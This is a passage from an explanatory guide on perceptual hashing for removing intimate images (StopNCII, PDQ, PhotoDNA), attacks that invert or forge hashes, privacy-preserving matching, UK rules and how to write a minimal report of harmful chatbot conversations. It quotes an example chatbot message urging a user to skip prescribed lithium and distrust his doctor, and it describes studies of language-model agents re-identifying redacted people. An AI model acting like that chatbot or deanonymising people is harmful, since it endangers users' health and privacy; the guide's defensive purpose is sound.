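This calculation measures how crowded the space of possible hashes is. It doesn't give PDQ's error rate, because real photographs aren't random images. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The average distance for PDQ was 128 bits, the same as for random hashes, but the closest pair differed by only 10 bits. If the hashes had been random, the chance of finding any pair within 31 bits among those 50 million comparisons would have been about 1 in 10³⁰.

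The two pictures in that pair may really have been alike. McKeown and Buchanan removed identical files from the collection, but photographers often post several nearly identical shots of the same scene. If every photograph had one near-duplicate among the million, about 50 of the comparisons would have been between near-duplicates. So the result shows that close hashes occur in real collections, but not how often unrelated pictures match.

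Pictures of the same type also tend to have similar hashes. Dalins and Wilson, of a joint Australian Federal Police and Monash University laboratory, and their police colleague Boudry calculated PDQ hashes for 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material. Some bits of the hashes were 1 noticeably more or less often than half the time. They expected something like this because pictures of one type share features. Intimate pictures also have common arrangements, such as a woman photographing herself in a bathroom mirror, so a threshold that works well on holiday photographs could produce more false matches among lawful nudes. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, treats false matches and missed copies as inherent limits of the method.

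### Copies that PDQ misses

Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Dalins and colleagues altered each of their images in several ways to measure what a threshold of 30 would miss. They found that 99.96% of copies converted to another format still matched. Most copies with added text also matched, as did nearly all of those reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side.

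Adding an opaque logo to the corner, a quarter as long as the image's shorter side, stopped PDQ from matching just over half the images. Cropping was more disruptive, since removing less than 5% of an image could push its hash past the threshold for a match, and removing about 20% left the hash almost as far from the original's as a random one. A person would still easily recognise the cropped picture. Rotating an image by more than about five degrees affected the hash similarly.

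Dalins and colleagues also calculated extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of each image. The extra hashes reduced the average distance between cropped images and their originals, but only to about 57 bits. To catch the cropped images, a service would have to nearly double its threshold, which would produce more false matches and slow down searches.

One hash may therefore not be enough for Ingrid. If she finds a cropped version of the fake, or one with a website's name across it, she should save and hash that version too. StopNCII doesn't let users add to an existing case, so she would have to open another.

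Videos are even harder to match. Facebook released a perceptual hash for video alongside PDQ. In the Australian tests, it matched videos well after compression and changes of format, but poorly after cropping or the addition of logos or a five-second title at the start. StopNCII doesn't list this hash among its algorithms and uses MD5 for videos instead.

### From sending the picture to sending the hash

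The earliest version of this method required victims to show the picture to a stranger. In a pilot that Facebook began in Australia in 2017, people who feared that someone would post an intimate picture sent it to themselves through Messenger. A Facebook employee looked at the picture and made a hash, which Facebook could use to stop a former partner from posting the picture on its site. The company later deleted the picture.

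Facebook released PDQ for others to use in August 2019. Hashes are much easier to share than the pictures themselves, and Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) presented sharing them as a way for companies and charities to work together. SWGfL and Meta (formerly Facebook) then created StopNCII, which moved the hashing to the user's own device. It began operating in December 2021, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *StopNCII.org*.

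SWGfL's *New Industry Partners Join StopNCII.org* reports that more than 12,000 people had opened cases after nearly a year. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* puts the totals at two million images and more than 785,000 cases by the service's fourth anniversary in late 2025. The number of people is probably lower than the number of cases, since anyone who has more than 20 files or finds another image later needs a new case. The totals also don't show how many images partners found and removed, because a hash counts even if nobody ever tries to post the image.

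### Which companies use the hashes

StopNCII works only with companies that have joined. The list from late 2025 has 17 services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Bing, OnlyFans, X and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Google is not on the list, but in September 2025 it was testing the hashes and expected to start using them in search within months, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). Even partner services mostly can't check private messages, because encryption prevents them from seeing the pictures.

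No dedicated AI image generator appears on the list. Some companies behind the listed services, including Microsoft and Meta, also offer image generation, but SWGfL names Bing, Facebook and Instagram rather than the AI tools. SWGfL doesn't say whether anyone compares newly generated pictures with the hashes. Some AI developers use other hash lists. Stability AI, which makes image models, has access to the Internet Watch Foundation's list of hashes of confirmed child abuse images.

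The forum showing Ingrid's picture is probably not a partner, and neither is the app that made it. Her hash may stop the fake from spreading to Instagram, where her patients and relatives might see it, but it will do nothing on the forum.

#### Does it work for deepfakes?

StopNCII accepts AI-generated pictures as long as the person shown has the file, according to its form and FAQ. There's no technical obstacle, because PDQ processes a fake exactly as it would a photograph. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* wrongly says that the service doesn't work for AI-generated pictures. Engadget may have misread the rule against submitting the original photograph behind a fake.

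But hashing one fake doesn't prevent the next one. Ingrid's former partner could put the wedding photograph through the app again and get a picture with a different pose and background, and therefore a different hash. If the app changed only small details, the new hash might still fall within 31 bits of the old one, but she couldn't rely on that. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* makes the same point about AI tools in general, which can produce new variants faster than anyone can add them to a database. And if her former partner keeps a fake on his phone and threatens to post it, Ingrid can't hash it with StopNCII until she gets a copy.

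### The UK's hash-matching rules

Joining StopNCII is voluntary, but many services in the UK now have a legal reason to use its hashes or something similar. The regulator Ofcom decided in its *Statement* (2026), published on May 18, to recommend hash matching for intimate images, using a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The deadline was September 30. Services that don't use hash matching must prove that they limit the spread of these images equally well by other means. Ofcom (2026) has warned that companies that breach their legal duties risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue.

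Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the version that went to Parliament, applies the measure only to some services. It covers large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and smaller high-risk services if they mainly host pornography, store and share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. It would not cover a high-risk forum with 50,000 British users and no particular focus on pornography.

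The draft also mentions services where users can "generate" pictures, but it only calls for checks on content that users share publicly. The app that made Ingrid's could fall under the measure if it has a public gallery, but not if it shows each picture only to the person who asked for it. Even in a public gallery, hash matching would look only for pictures already in the database. A government statement of June 1, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), describes the purpose as stopping people from uploading "known" images again.

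Services should use perceptual hashes for photographs. They may use cryptographic hashes for video if their database offers nothing better, which allows for StopNCII's use of MD5.

#### When a person checks the match

Ofcom counts a hash as verified if someone determined that the picture was illegal before the hash went into the database. Hashes that people make through StopNCII are unverified because the service keeps their pictures private, as Ingrid wants, so no one can check them. Meta said in late 2025 that it would soon share hashes of pictures it had already removed from its own services, and those could count as verified.

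The first time a picture on a service matches an unverified hash, the service should review the picture before deciding whether it is illegal. After that, it may remove further matches automatically if it has good reason to trust its system. If it changes the settings of its matching software, the next match counts as a first match again. Ingrid should therefore expect that someone at each company where the fake appears may look at it, probably once. It's also possible that no one will, because Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) allows services to use software to judge whether a picture is intimate.

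Ofcom does not set a percentage of matches that people must review. A service that uses a loose threshold or unverified hashes will probably need more human review, unless it has other software to confirm the matches. It may need less if its system is reliable and waiting for a moderator would leave an abusive picture online. The service should also consider how quickly it could reverse a mistake and how the mistake would harm the person who posted the picture, such as a performer who loses her account and the income from it.

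The guidance asks services to check undetected pictures as well as matches, including pictures that users have reported, because checking only the matches would never reveal the copies that the software missed. If a moderator finds a picture that the software should have caught, the service should count it as a system failure. The service should also review its settings at least every six months and record in writing how it chose them.

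A hash that belongs in the database can still match the wrong picture. Suppose a moderator finds that a lawful picture of another woman has matched Ingrid's hash at a distance of 24 bits. The service should leave that picture up, but the match doesn't show whether Ingrid's hash belongs in the database, because the hash came from a different picture. Under Ofcom's draft, a service can reject a hash based on a perceptual match only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical.

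## Protecting a hash list from leaks and false entries

After Ingrid opens a StopNCII case, her picture's hash goes to the companies behind 17 services, and someone could steal the hash list from any of those companies. NCMEC shares the hashes from its Take It Down service in much the same way, and it assures young people that pictures "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values".

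A stolen list could hurt Ingrid even if that were true. Her former partner probably still has the picture. He could hash it with the free PDQ software, look for the result in the list and learn that she has reported him.

### Rebuilding a picture from its hash

Nobody can recover the exact picture from a hash alone. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.6 million bits, while a PDQ hash has 256, so a vast number of different pictures share each hash. An attacker can only produce a plausible guess, using software trained on many similar pictures to fill in what the hash leaves out. The guess may look sharp even where the details are wrong.

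Microsoft used to describe PhotoDNA hashes as irreversible. Athalye challenged this in 2021 in *Inverting PhotoDNA*, recovering rough faces and body shapes from the hashes. Hawkes and three colleagues then tested four kinds of hash in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*: PDQ, PhotoDNA, Apple's NeuralHash and the simpler aHash. They trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. When they gave it the hashes of other celebrity photographs, it reproduced many features of the original faces, including hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background.

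Hawkes and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstructed faces were not a perfect match. They didn't test whether a viewer could identify the person, and they used no bodies or intimate pictures. They scored each reconstruction by hashing it and counting how many bits agreed with the original's hash. For reconstructions from PDQ hashes, the average agreement was 54.8% when measured with PDQ and 65.6% with aHash. Two unrelated photographs agree on about half their PDQ bits, so the PDQ score is only slightly above chance, although the paper argues that even 50% would mean the generator had recovered half of the picture's features. The best reconstruction from a PDQ hash still differed from the original by 78 PDQ bits, so a service using the usual threshold of 31 wouldn't have recognised it as the same picture.

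Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They tried to reconstruct handwritten digits and a varied set of photographs, as well as celebrity faces, from hashes. They had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and nobody could have recognised a person from the results. They failed with the varied photographs. They suggest that software does better on faces because faces are so alike, and the software mostly reproduces their shared features.

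Hawkes and colleagues trained their software partly to produce realistic images, which encourages convincing but invented details, so their method can make a hash look more revealing than it is. Madden and colleagues penalised errors in individual pixels, which encourages blurring where details are uncertain, so their method can make a hash look safer than it is. The groups also defined success differently. If a hash revealed that a dark-haired woman was standing on the left of a pale room, but not who she was, Hawkes and colleagues would count that as a leak. Madden and colleagues were mainly asking whether someone could recognise her.

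Later work has weakened the case for PhotoDNA. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) derives a mathematical description of the algorithm and recovers the rough shapes in images from their hashes. The attacks were tested on a large, varied set of images, so PhotoDNA's weakness isn't limited to celebrity portraits. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft has confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

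The evidence about PDQ is less clear. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports reconstructing faces in detail, but from hashes that a neural network produces. Such networks learn to give similar hashes to pictures of the same person or kind of thing. PDQ records only the broad layout of light and dark, and its hashes are less than a quarter as long as PhotoDNA's. PDQ hashes probably reveal less, but StopNCII uses both PDQ and PhotoDNA.

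NCMEC's promise is therefore too strong. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about their results and received no reply. They advise people to hash a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect it on a partner's service. Ingrid's picture is already on a forum, so she loses little by hashing it. A teenager facing blackmail also has serious reason to expect the picture to appear. The advice matters most to someone considering hashing old private pictures just in case.

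### False entries and wrong matches

Because StopNCII can't check what its users submit, the head teacher in Colette's case could submit the hash of a newspaper's photograph of him arriving at court and claim that the picture was intimate. If a partner removed every match automatically, the photograph would disappear from its service. A moderator who looked at it should leave it up, but someone who submitted thousands of such hashes could waste a lot of moderators' time.

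A legitimate entry can also match the wrong picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, looked for accidental matches among 202,599 celebrity photographs. They tried two PhotoDNA thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended, since Microsoft doesn't publish its own. They found one pair of clearly different pictures with matching hashes at the stricter threshold and 32 pairs at the looser one. They found no such pairs among photographs without people.

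At a rate of one false match per roughly 20 billion pairs, a service that compares each upload with a list of two million hashes would wrongly flag about one upload in 10,000. At the looser threshold, it would wrongly flag about one in 300. These are rough estimates, because the first rests on a single match and most uploads aren't celebrity portraits. Both are still far higher than the European Commission's figure for PhotoDNA of no more than one false match in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-inventor, which doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

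People can also create false matches on purpose. Deryck and colleagues altered pictures so that their PhotoDNA hashes matched those of different pictures. This took seconds or minutes on a laptop and nearly always worked. An attacker could get someone into trouble by sending them a harmless-looking picture that matches a listed one. A stolen list would make this easier by supplying hashes to match. The attacker could also submit to the list an intimate picture whose hash matches somebody else's lawful photograph. Even a moderator who checked the submitted picture would see nothing wrong.

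#### Missed copies

Altered pictures can also evade a hash list. Deryck and colleagues changed pictures so that they looked the same to a person but no longer matched their old PhotoDNA hashes. Madden and colleagues describe PDQ as robust against this kind of evasion, because at most 1% of their attempts changed more than 30% of the bits without visibly spoiling the picture. But 30% of a PDQ hash is about 77 bits, and a service with a threshold of 31 bits would miss copies with far fewer changed bits than that. When Madden and colleagues counted any change above 10%, or about 26 bits, their best method succeeded 64% of the time.

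Ordinary editing can have the same effect. Madden and colleagues applied a vignette filter, which darkens the edges of a picture, to 1,000 photographs, and the PDQ hash changed by more than 51 bits for 67% of them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that PhotoDNA missed between 18% and 24% of identical or nearly identical photographs, depending on the threshold. Some of those were separate shots in almost the same pose, which a system for finding copies could reasonably miss.

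### Reducing the damage

The simplest protection is to give the list to fewer people. Microsoft makes companies that use PhotoDNA sign non-disclosure agreements, but a working copy of the software leaked in 2021 anyway. StopNCII could keep the list on its own server instead of distributing it. Instagram would send the hash of each upload, and StopNCII would reply whether it matched. Someone who broke into Instagram could not then steal the list. But StopNCII would receive a hash of every picture people posted, including those unrelated to abuse, and an Instagram employee could still test pictures against the list one at a time.

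Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some of each hash's bits at random. Flipping 10% made the faces they rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes much less accurate. With PDQ, however, that would use up about 26 of the 31 bits by which a copy can differ from the listed hash and still match. If resizing had already changed 10 bits, the copy would differ by about 34 bits, and the service would miss it.

Expiry dates limit how many hashes a thief can steal at once and clear out false entries that nobody renews. But abusive pictures can reappear years later. StopNCII could let Ingrid renew her entry with her case number and PIN, so it wouldn't need to keep her email address. Partners would also have to delete expired hashes.

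Human review catches the head teacher's trick, which is one reason Ofcom recommends it for hashes that nobody has verified. But moderators make mistakes, so people need a way to appeal when a service removes their pictures. Appeals can be slow, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that users may lose access to their accounts and personal data in the meantime.

A successful appeal should also lead someone to check the list. If moderators at several companies keep finding that one hash matches only lawful pictures, StopNCII has good reason to suspect that the entry is false. It can spot this pattern only if its partners report their rejected matches as well as their confirmed ones.

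### Finding matches without sharing the list

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. Hawkes and colleagues propose it for services like Take It Down. Each company would learn which of its own pictures people had reported but would not receive the rest of the list.

Suppose a charity has a list of three hashes, 12, 45 and 78, and a platform has two pictures with the hashes 45 and 90. In a simple version of the method, each side disguises numbers by raising them to a secret power, dividing by 107 and keeping the remainder. The charity's secret power is 3 and the platform's is 5.

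1. The charity disguises its list and sends the result to the platform. For example, 12³ is 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 107.
2. The platform applies its own secret power to the numbers it receives and keeps the results.
3. The platform disguises the hashes of its two pictures and sends them to the charity.
4. The charity applies its secret power to these and sends them back in the same order.
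5. The platform compares the two sets of doubly disguised numbers.

| | Charity's list | Platform's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original hashes | 12, 45, 78 | 45, 90 |
| After the owner's secret power | 16, 68, 7 | 98, 33 |
| After both secret powers | 83, 20, 8 | 20, 92 |

The number 20 appears in both columns of the last row because raising 45 to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same remainder as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. The platform knows that 20 came from its first picture, so it can send that picture for review. It doesn't learn the hashes 12 and 78, and the charity doesn't learn 45 or 90 from the platform. With numbers this small, either side could discover the other's secret by trying every power. Real systems use numbers too large for this to be practical.

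With this method, the platform still learns how long the charity's list is, and the charity learns how many pictures the platform is checking. The platform also learns which pictures match, because it has to remove them. Nothing forces it to enter only pictures that users have uploaded, so an employee could add the hash of Ingrid's picture to find out whether she had reported it. The charity could limit the number of hashes a platform may check, but a limit high enough for Instagram would still leave room for one extra hash.

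#### Near matches are much harder

The disguise that protects the hashes also hides how similar they are. In the example, 45 becomes 20, but 46 becomes 93. A copy of Ingrid's picture whose hash differed by a single bit would therefore go unnoticed. The charity can't solve this by listing every hash that would count as a match, since more than 10³⁸ possible PDQ hashes differ from hers by 31 bits or fewer.

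Cryptographers are working on "fuzzy" private set intersection, which finds items that are close but not identical. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents a method that requires work in proportion to the number of items, the number of coordinates that describe each item, and the distance threshold. With a refinement, doubling the threshold adds a fixed amount of work instead of doubling the work. The paper also lists conditions that various methods require, such as a minimum distance between any two items in a set. A real hash list could easily break that condition, because people often report several similar pictures.

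Some fuzzy methods are only practical for items with a few coordinates, such as positions on a map. One protocol in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) creates 2ᵈ table entries for each of one party's items, where d is the number of coordinates. That is eight entries for an item with three coordinates, but it would be about 10⁷⁷ for a PDQ hash if each bit counted as a coordinate.

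Size is a problem even for exact matching. Hawkes and colleagues point out that companies like Instagram store billions of pictures, while the lists of reported hashes are much smaller. Some methods handle sets of very different sizes, and others let an outside organisation do some of the work. The researchers knew of none that did both, and planned to design one.

### Checking a list that nobody may see

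Private set intersection hides the list from the companies that use it, so they can't check it for false entries. Apple ran into this problem in August 2021, when it announced a plan to look for known CSAM among the photos people uploaded to iCloud. Each iPhone would carry an encrypted list of hashes. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compare it with the list and attach an encrypted record of the result, which the phone couldn't read. Apple could open the records of matching photos only once an account had more than a set number of matches, initially about 30. Its staff would then look at small versions of those photos before reporting anyone to NCMEC.

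The threshold protected people from accidental matches, of which Apple (2021) reported only three in its own tests of 100 million photographs. But many critics were more worried about what was on the list. A government might press Apple or NCMEC to add the hash of a protest leaflet, for example, and iPhone owners would have no way of knowing.

Apple had assumed in its security review that the wrong pictures might get onto the list, by mistake or through coercion. It would therefore use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. It would also publish a short fingerprint of the encrypted list so that people could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. Outside auditors could confirm that the list contained only hashes those organisations had in common.

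The auditors would not see the pictures, however, so they could confirm that two organisations had supplied a hash but not that the matching picture was illegal. Apple's staff might notice a false entry when they reviewed the matches, but iPhone owners would have to trust them to refuse to report it. Apple dropped the plan and said in August 2023 that it couldn't have built the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

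Cryptography could have provided somewhat stronger guarantees. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's encrypted table needed spare room, where a dishonest company could hide extra hashes. The article suggests that an organisation such as NCMEC could certify the genuine entries. Apple could then show that the rest of the table was random filler by using a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

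Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, propose three checks for systems like Apple's. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the list. The list's operator could prove that a particular lawful picture was not on it. Users would eventually find out if the system had wrongly flagged one of their pictures.

Certification by outside groups would help StopNCII less than it would help a list of confirmed CSAM. Nobody at StopNCII has seen Ingrid's picture, so no outside group can certify that her hash belongs there. An auditor could still check that every hash came from a user's case and not from StopNCII's staff.

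The second could help the newspaper in Colette's case, which could ask for proof that its photograph of the head teacher was not on the list. With approximate matching, the proof would also have to show that no hash on the list was close enough to match. But StopNCII couldn't offer such proofs to everyone. Ingrid's former partner could ask for one about her picture, and if StopNCII couldn't provide it, he would know that she had reported him.

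## Reporting a conversation and proving who you are

Ingrid can report her picture by its hash because copies of a picture look alike. Owen and Colette are reporting text, and a chatbot can word the same claim in many ways. One employer may read that a court convicted Colette of theft. The next may read that she stole from a school and got a suspended sentence. Both answers do the same damage, but their cryptographic hashes are completely different.

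A hash wouldn't keep the accusation secret either, because anyone who can guess a short sentence can check the guess by comparing hashes. Software can match sentences by meaning if it turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. But researchers have reconstructed short passages almost word for word from their embeddings, so sending an embedding would give Colette little more privacy than sending the sentence.

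In Rhys's case, the harm built up over seven weeks of conversation that nobody else has had, so a hash of the transcript would match nothing. Someone has to read at least some of the transcript, and Owen needs to keep that portion small.

### What a feedback button sends

The quickest way to complain about an answer is to press the thumbs-down button under it. When a user does this, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all collect much more than a vote on that answer.

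According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating lets the company train its models on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning off the Keep Activity setting stops Google from using future chats to improve its models, unless the user sends feedback. In that case, Google also takes the user's last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps.

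| Product | What goes with the rating | How long the company keeps it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation | No period given for feedback | Possible, even after opting out |
| Claude | The whole conversation | Up to 5 years | Possible |
| Gemini, with Keep Activity off | The last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years | Yes |

Anthropic removes the user's ID before it uses the feedback, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. Neither step removes a name that the user typed into the chat. If Rhys had used one of these products and rated an answer, the company would have received his psychiatrist's name along with the rating.

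People read some of this material. Google sends feedback to specially trained reviewers. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to look at users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only model improvement, so a support worker can still read a complaint. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about how private their conversations are.

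Deleting the chat afterwards may not erase the developer's copy. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Once Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

A written form is therefore safer than a button, since the reporter chooses what text to include. But OpenAI may also train on support conversations if the user has left training switched on, so it is safer for anyone with an account to turn it off before writing in.

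Rhys's companion app differs because its feedback button sends reports to the app's maker, which handles them under its own policy. The developer of the underlying model may have little of the conversation left to review. OpenAI, for example, normally deletes business customers' inputs and its models' replies after 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A developer with that rule would already have deleted almost the first three weeks of Rhys's conversation. Owen should ask the app's maker, in writing, to preserve its copy.

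### When a court asks for the logs

A court can override a company's retention policy. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and they wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copied passages. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order expressly included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

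The obligation ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI says it still holds some user data from April to September of that year, controlled by a small legal and security team, so someone who deleted a painful conversation that June can't be sure it is gone.

The publishers also wanted to see conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times first asked for 1.4 billion of them. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the publishers later asked the court for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed. OpenAI then fought an order to hand over that sample and lost its appeal to the district judge in January 2026.

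OpenAI had compared its users' privacy to that of people whose calls were wiretapped in an earlier case. The judge disagreed because investigators had recorded those calls secretly, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). He also found that conversations containing no copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence, reasoning that would cover almost any chat. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older logs as well (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

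OpenAI removed or masked personal details in the 20 million conversations and restricted what the Times could copy. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the publishers complain that OpenAI redacted so much that the logs were "unusable". Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question in early November.

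The users in that lawsuit are bystanders, but a harm report is more likely to matter in a case about the harm itself, where the conversation is central evidence. In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The judge also had most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

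The public has a much stronger interest in a killer's messages than in Rhys's. But if Rhys's family sued, both sides would want Owen's report. The family would need the company's logs to prove what the chatbot wrote, so preserving them could help. Owen can control only what he puts in his report, not what a court does with it.

### Writing a minimal report

A first report needs enough detail for the company to recognise the problem and decide whether to investigate. Owen could write his in six steps.

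1. Name the app, the model and version if the app shows them, and the dates of the conversation.
2. Describe the behaviour in a sentence: "The chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed lithium."
3. Describe the harm in another: "He stopped taking it."
4. Copy the shortest passage that shows the behaviour, and add an earlier one only if the first makes no sense without it.
5. Replace each name with a label, and use the same label for the same person throughout.
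6. List what else exists, such as the other screenshots, and offer to discuss sharing it if the company explains why it needs it.

The labels must be consistent because the pattern is part of the evidence. If the psychiatrist is "DOCTOR" in one passage and "a woman" in the next, an engineer can't see that the chatbot kept returning to the same person. Owen should keep the list of labels and real names, but not in his email.

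He should also type the passage out instead of sending a screenshot. A screenshot may show a profile picture or a notification from someone else, and people sometimes cover names with a marker tool that leaves them faintly readable.

If the company asks for more, Owen can release it in stages. An engineer may need only the messages from the previous evening. Before sending them, Owen should ask the company who will read them and when it will delete them, and then check with Rhys.

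Owen can put his eleven photographs in one file and include the file's cryptographic hash in his first report. If he sends the file a month later, the company can hash it and confirm that he hasn't changed anything since. The hash can't prove that the photographs were genuine to begin with, and the company needs its own records for that.

### What the remaining details give away

Suppose Owen picks this message from the chatbot:

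> You're right to be suspicious, Rhys. Dr Pryce raised your lithium to 1,000 mg the week after you complained about her to the Penmor clinic. You've tuned the organ at Penmor Cathedral for eleven years, so you know when something is off. Skip tonight's dose and see how clear you feel.

He replaces the names:

> You're right to be suspicious, [USER]. [DOCTOR] raised your lithium to 1,000 mg the week after you complained about her to the [TOWN] clinic. You've tuned the organ at [TOWN] Cathedral for eleven years, so you know when something is off. Skip tonight's dose and see how clear you feel.

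Very few people tune cathedral organs, so this is less anonymous than it looks. The Church of England has only about forty cathedrals, and organ builders like to list the instruments they look after. Someone could search for all of them in an afternoon, then look for a tuner who started eleven years ago. Owen's email address might make the search unnecessary, since he and Rhys probably share a surname.

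The organ has nothing to do with the fault, so Owen can cut it, along with the clinic and the exact dose:

> You're right to be suspicious, [USER]. [DOCTOR] raised your lithium the week after you complained about her. […] Skip tonight's dose and see how clear you feel.

This version keeps the drug, the encouragement of his suspicion and the dangerous instruction. A stranger would have little to search for, but Dr Pryce would probably recognise her patient, and his wife might too.

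The company can also identify Rhys if it still has the chat, because an employee can search its records for the exact words. Owen may want the company to do this, since it would show that the message is real. If Rhys hasn't agreed to it, Owen should either say so in the report or describe the message in his own words, though the company may find a description harder to believe.

#### How well does automatic redaction work?

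Language models with web search have made it easier to identify unnamed people from details in a text. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 822 invented interviews, each based on the public web pages of a real person who had taken part in a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The interviews didn't name their subjects, but the five best set-ups each identified between 47% and 48.3% of them.

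Wen and Li then used Presidio, a redaction tool from Microsoft, to mask the remaining names and places in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. At least one of their 12 set-ups still identified the subject in 85.3% of these interviews. Presidio looks for set categories, such as names and locations, and changed only 0.42% of the characters. The models could work from ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years, like the line about the organ.

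Two other methods worked better. The attackers' average success rate was 75.1% without redaction and 62% after Presidio. It fell to 35.1% when Wen and Li cut passages selected by a model they had trained on earlier attacks, and to 34.2% when they replaced true details with plausible false ones. False details are a bad idea in a harm report because an engineer might investigate them. They also didn't always mislead the attackers, some of which treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

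These figures overstate the risk to someone like Rhys. Every subject had a public presence online, and Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews because models could already identify the people in them. In 1,250 real, anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when checked. The risk is probably higher than 3.4% for an organ tuner with a page on his employer's website and lower for a retired man who never goes online.

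*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 redaction tools on invented medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. It counted a person as identified if an attacking model recovered an identifier such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the possibilities to fewer than about five people in the US.

| How the text gives the personal details | Identified after redaction, average of all tools |
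|---|---|
| Stated in the usual form | 44% |
| Stated in an unusual form, such as slang | 69% |
| Only implied | 28% |

The last figure looks best because the attacker could identify only 32% of those people before any redaction, so the tools barely helped. The attacker was GPT-4.1, an old model by now, and newer ones may infer more. On a smaller set of texts with details in the usual form, the rate after Presidio also differed by language, at 48% in English and 88% in Spanish.

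The method that worked best has a single model repeatedly try to work out the personal details and then rewrite the text to hide them. When Krčo and colleagues supplied the exact list of details to hide, the attacker identified only 2% of people whose details appeared in the usual form, compared with 56% when they used Presidio's general list. Owen has an advantage over any general tool because he knows what is unusual about his brother, so he should do the final check himself, reading the text as a neighbour of Rhys's would.

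Software can still help with the labels. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that replaces personal details with realistic stand-ins, and reports that in its own test a Claude model recovered none of the original values in 100 attempts. But the test measured only whether the model could undo the swaps. A searcher could still identify Rhys from the organ without recovering his name from "[USER]". Owen should use a tool that runs on his own computer, since pasting the transcript into an online chatbot would give it to another company.

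### Letting someone else remove the names

Pilots can discuss a mistake in detail without leaving their names on file. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Dai and colleagues cite as an inspiration for their proposal, has taken reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates these workers, funds the system, but NASA runs it.

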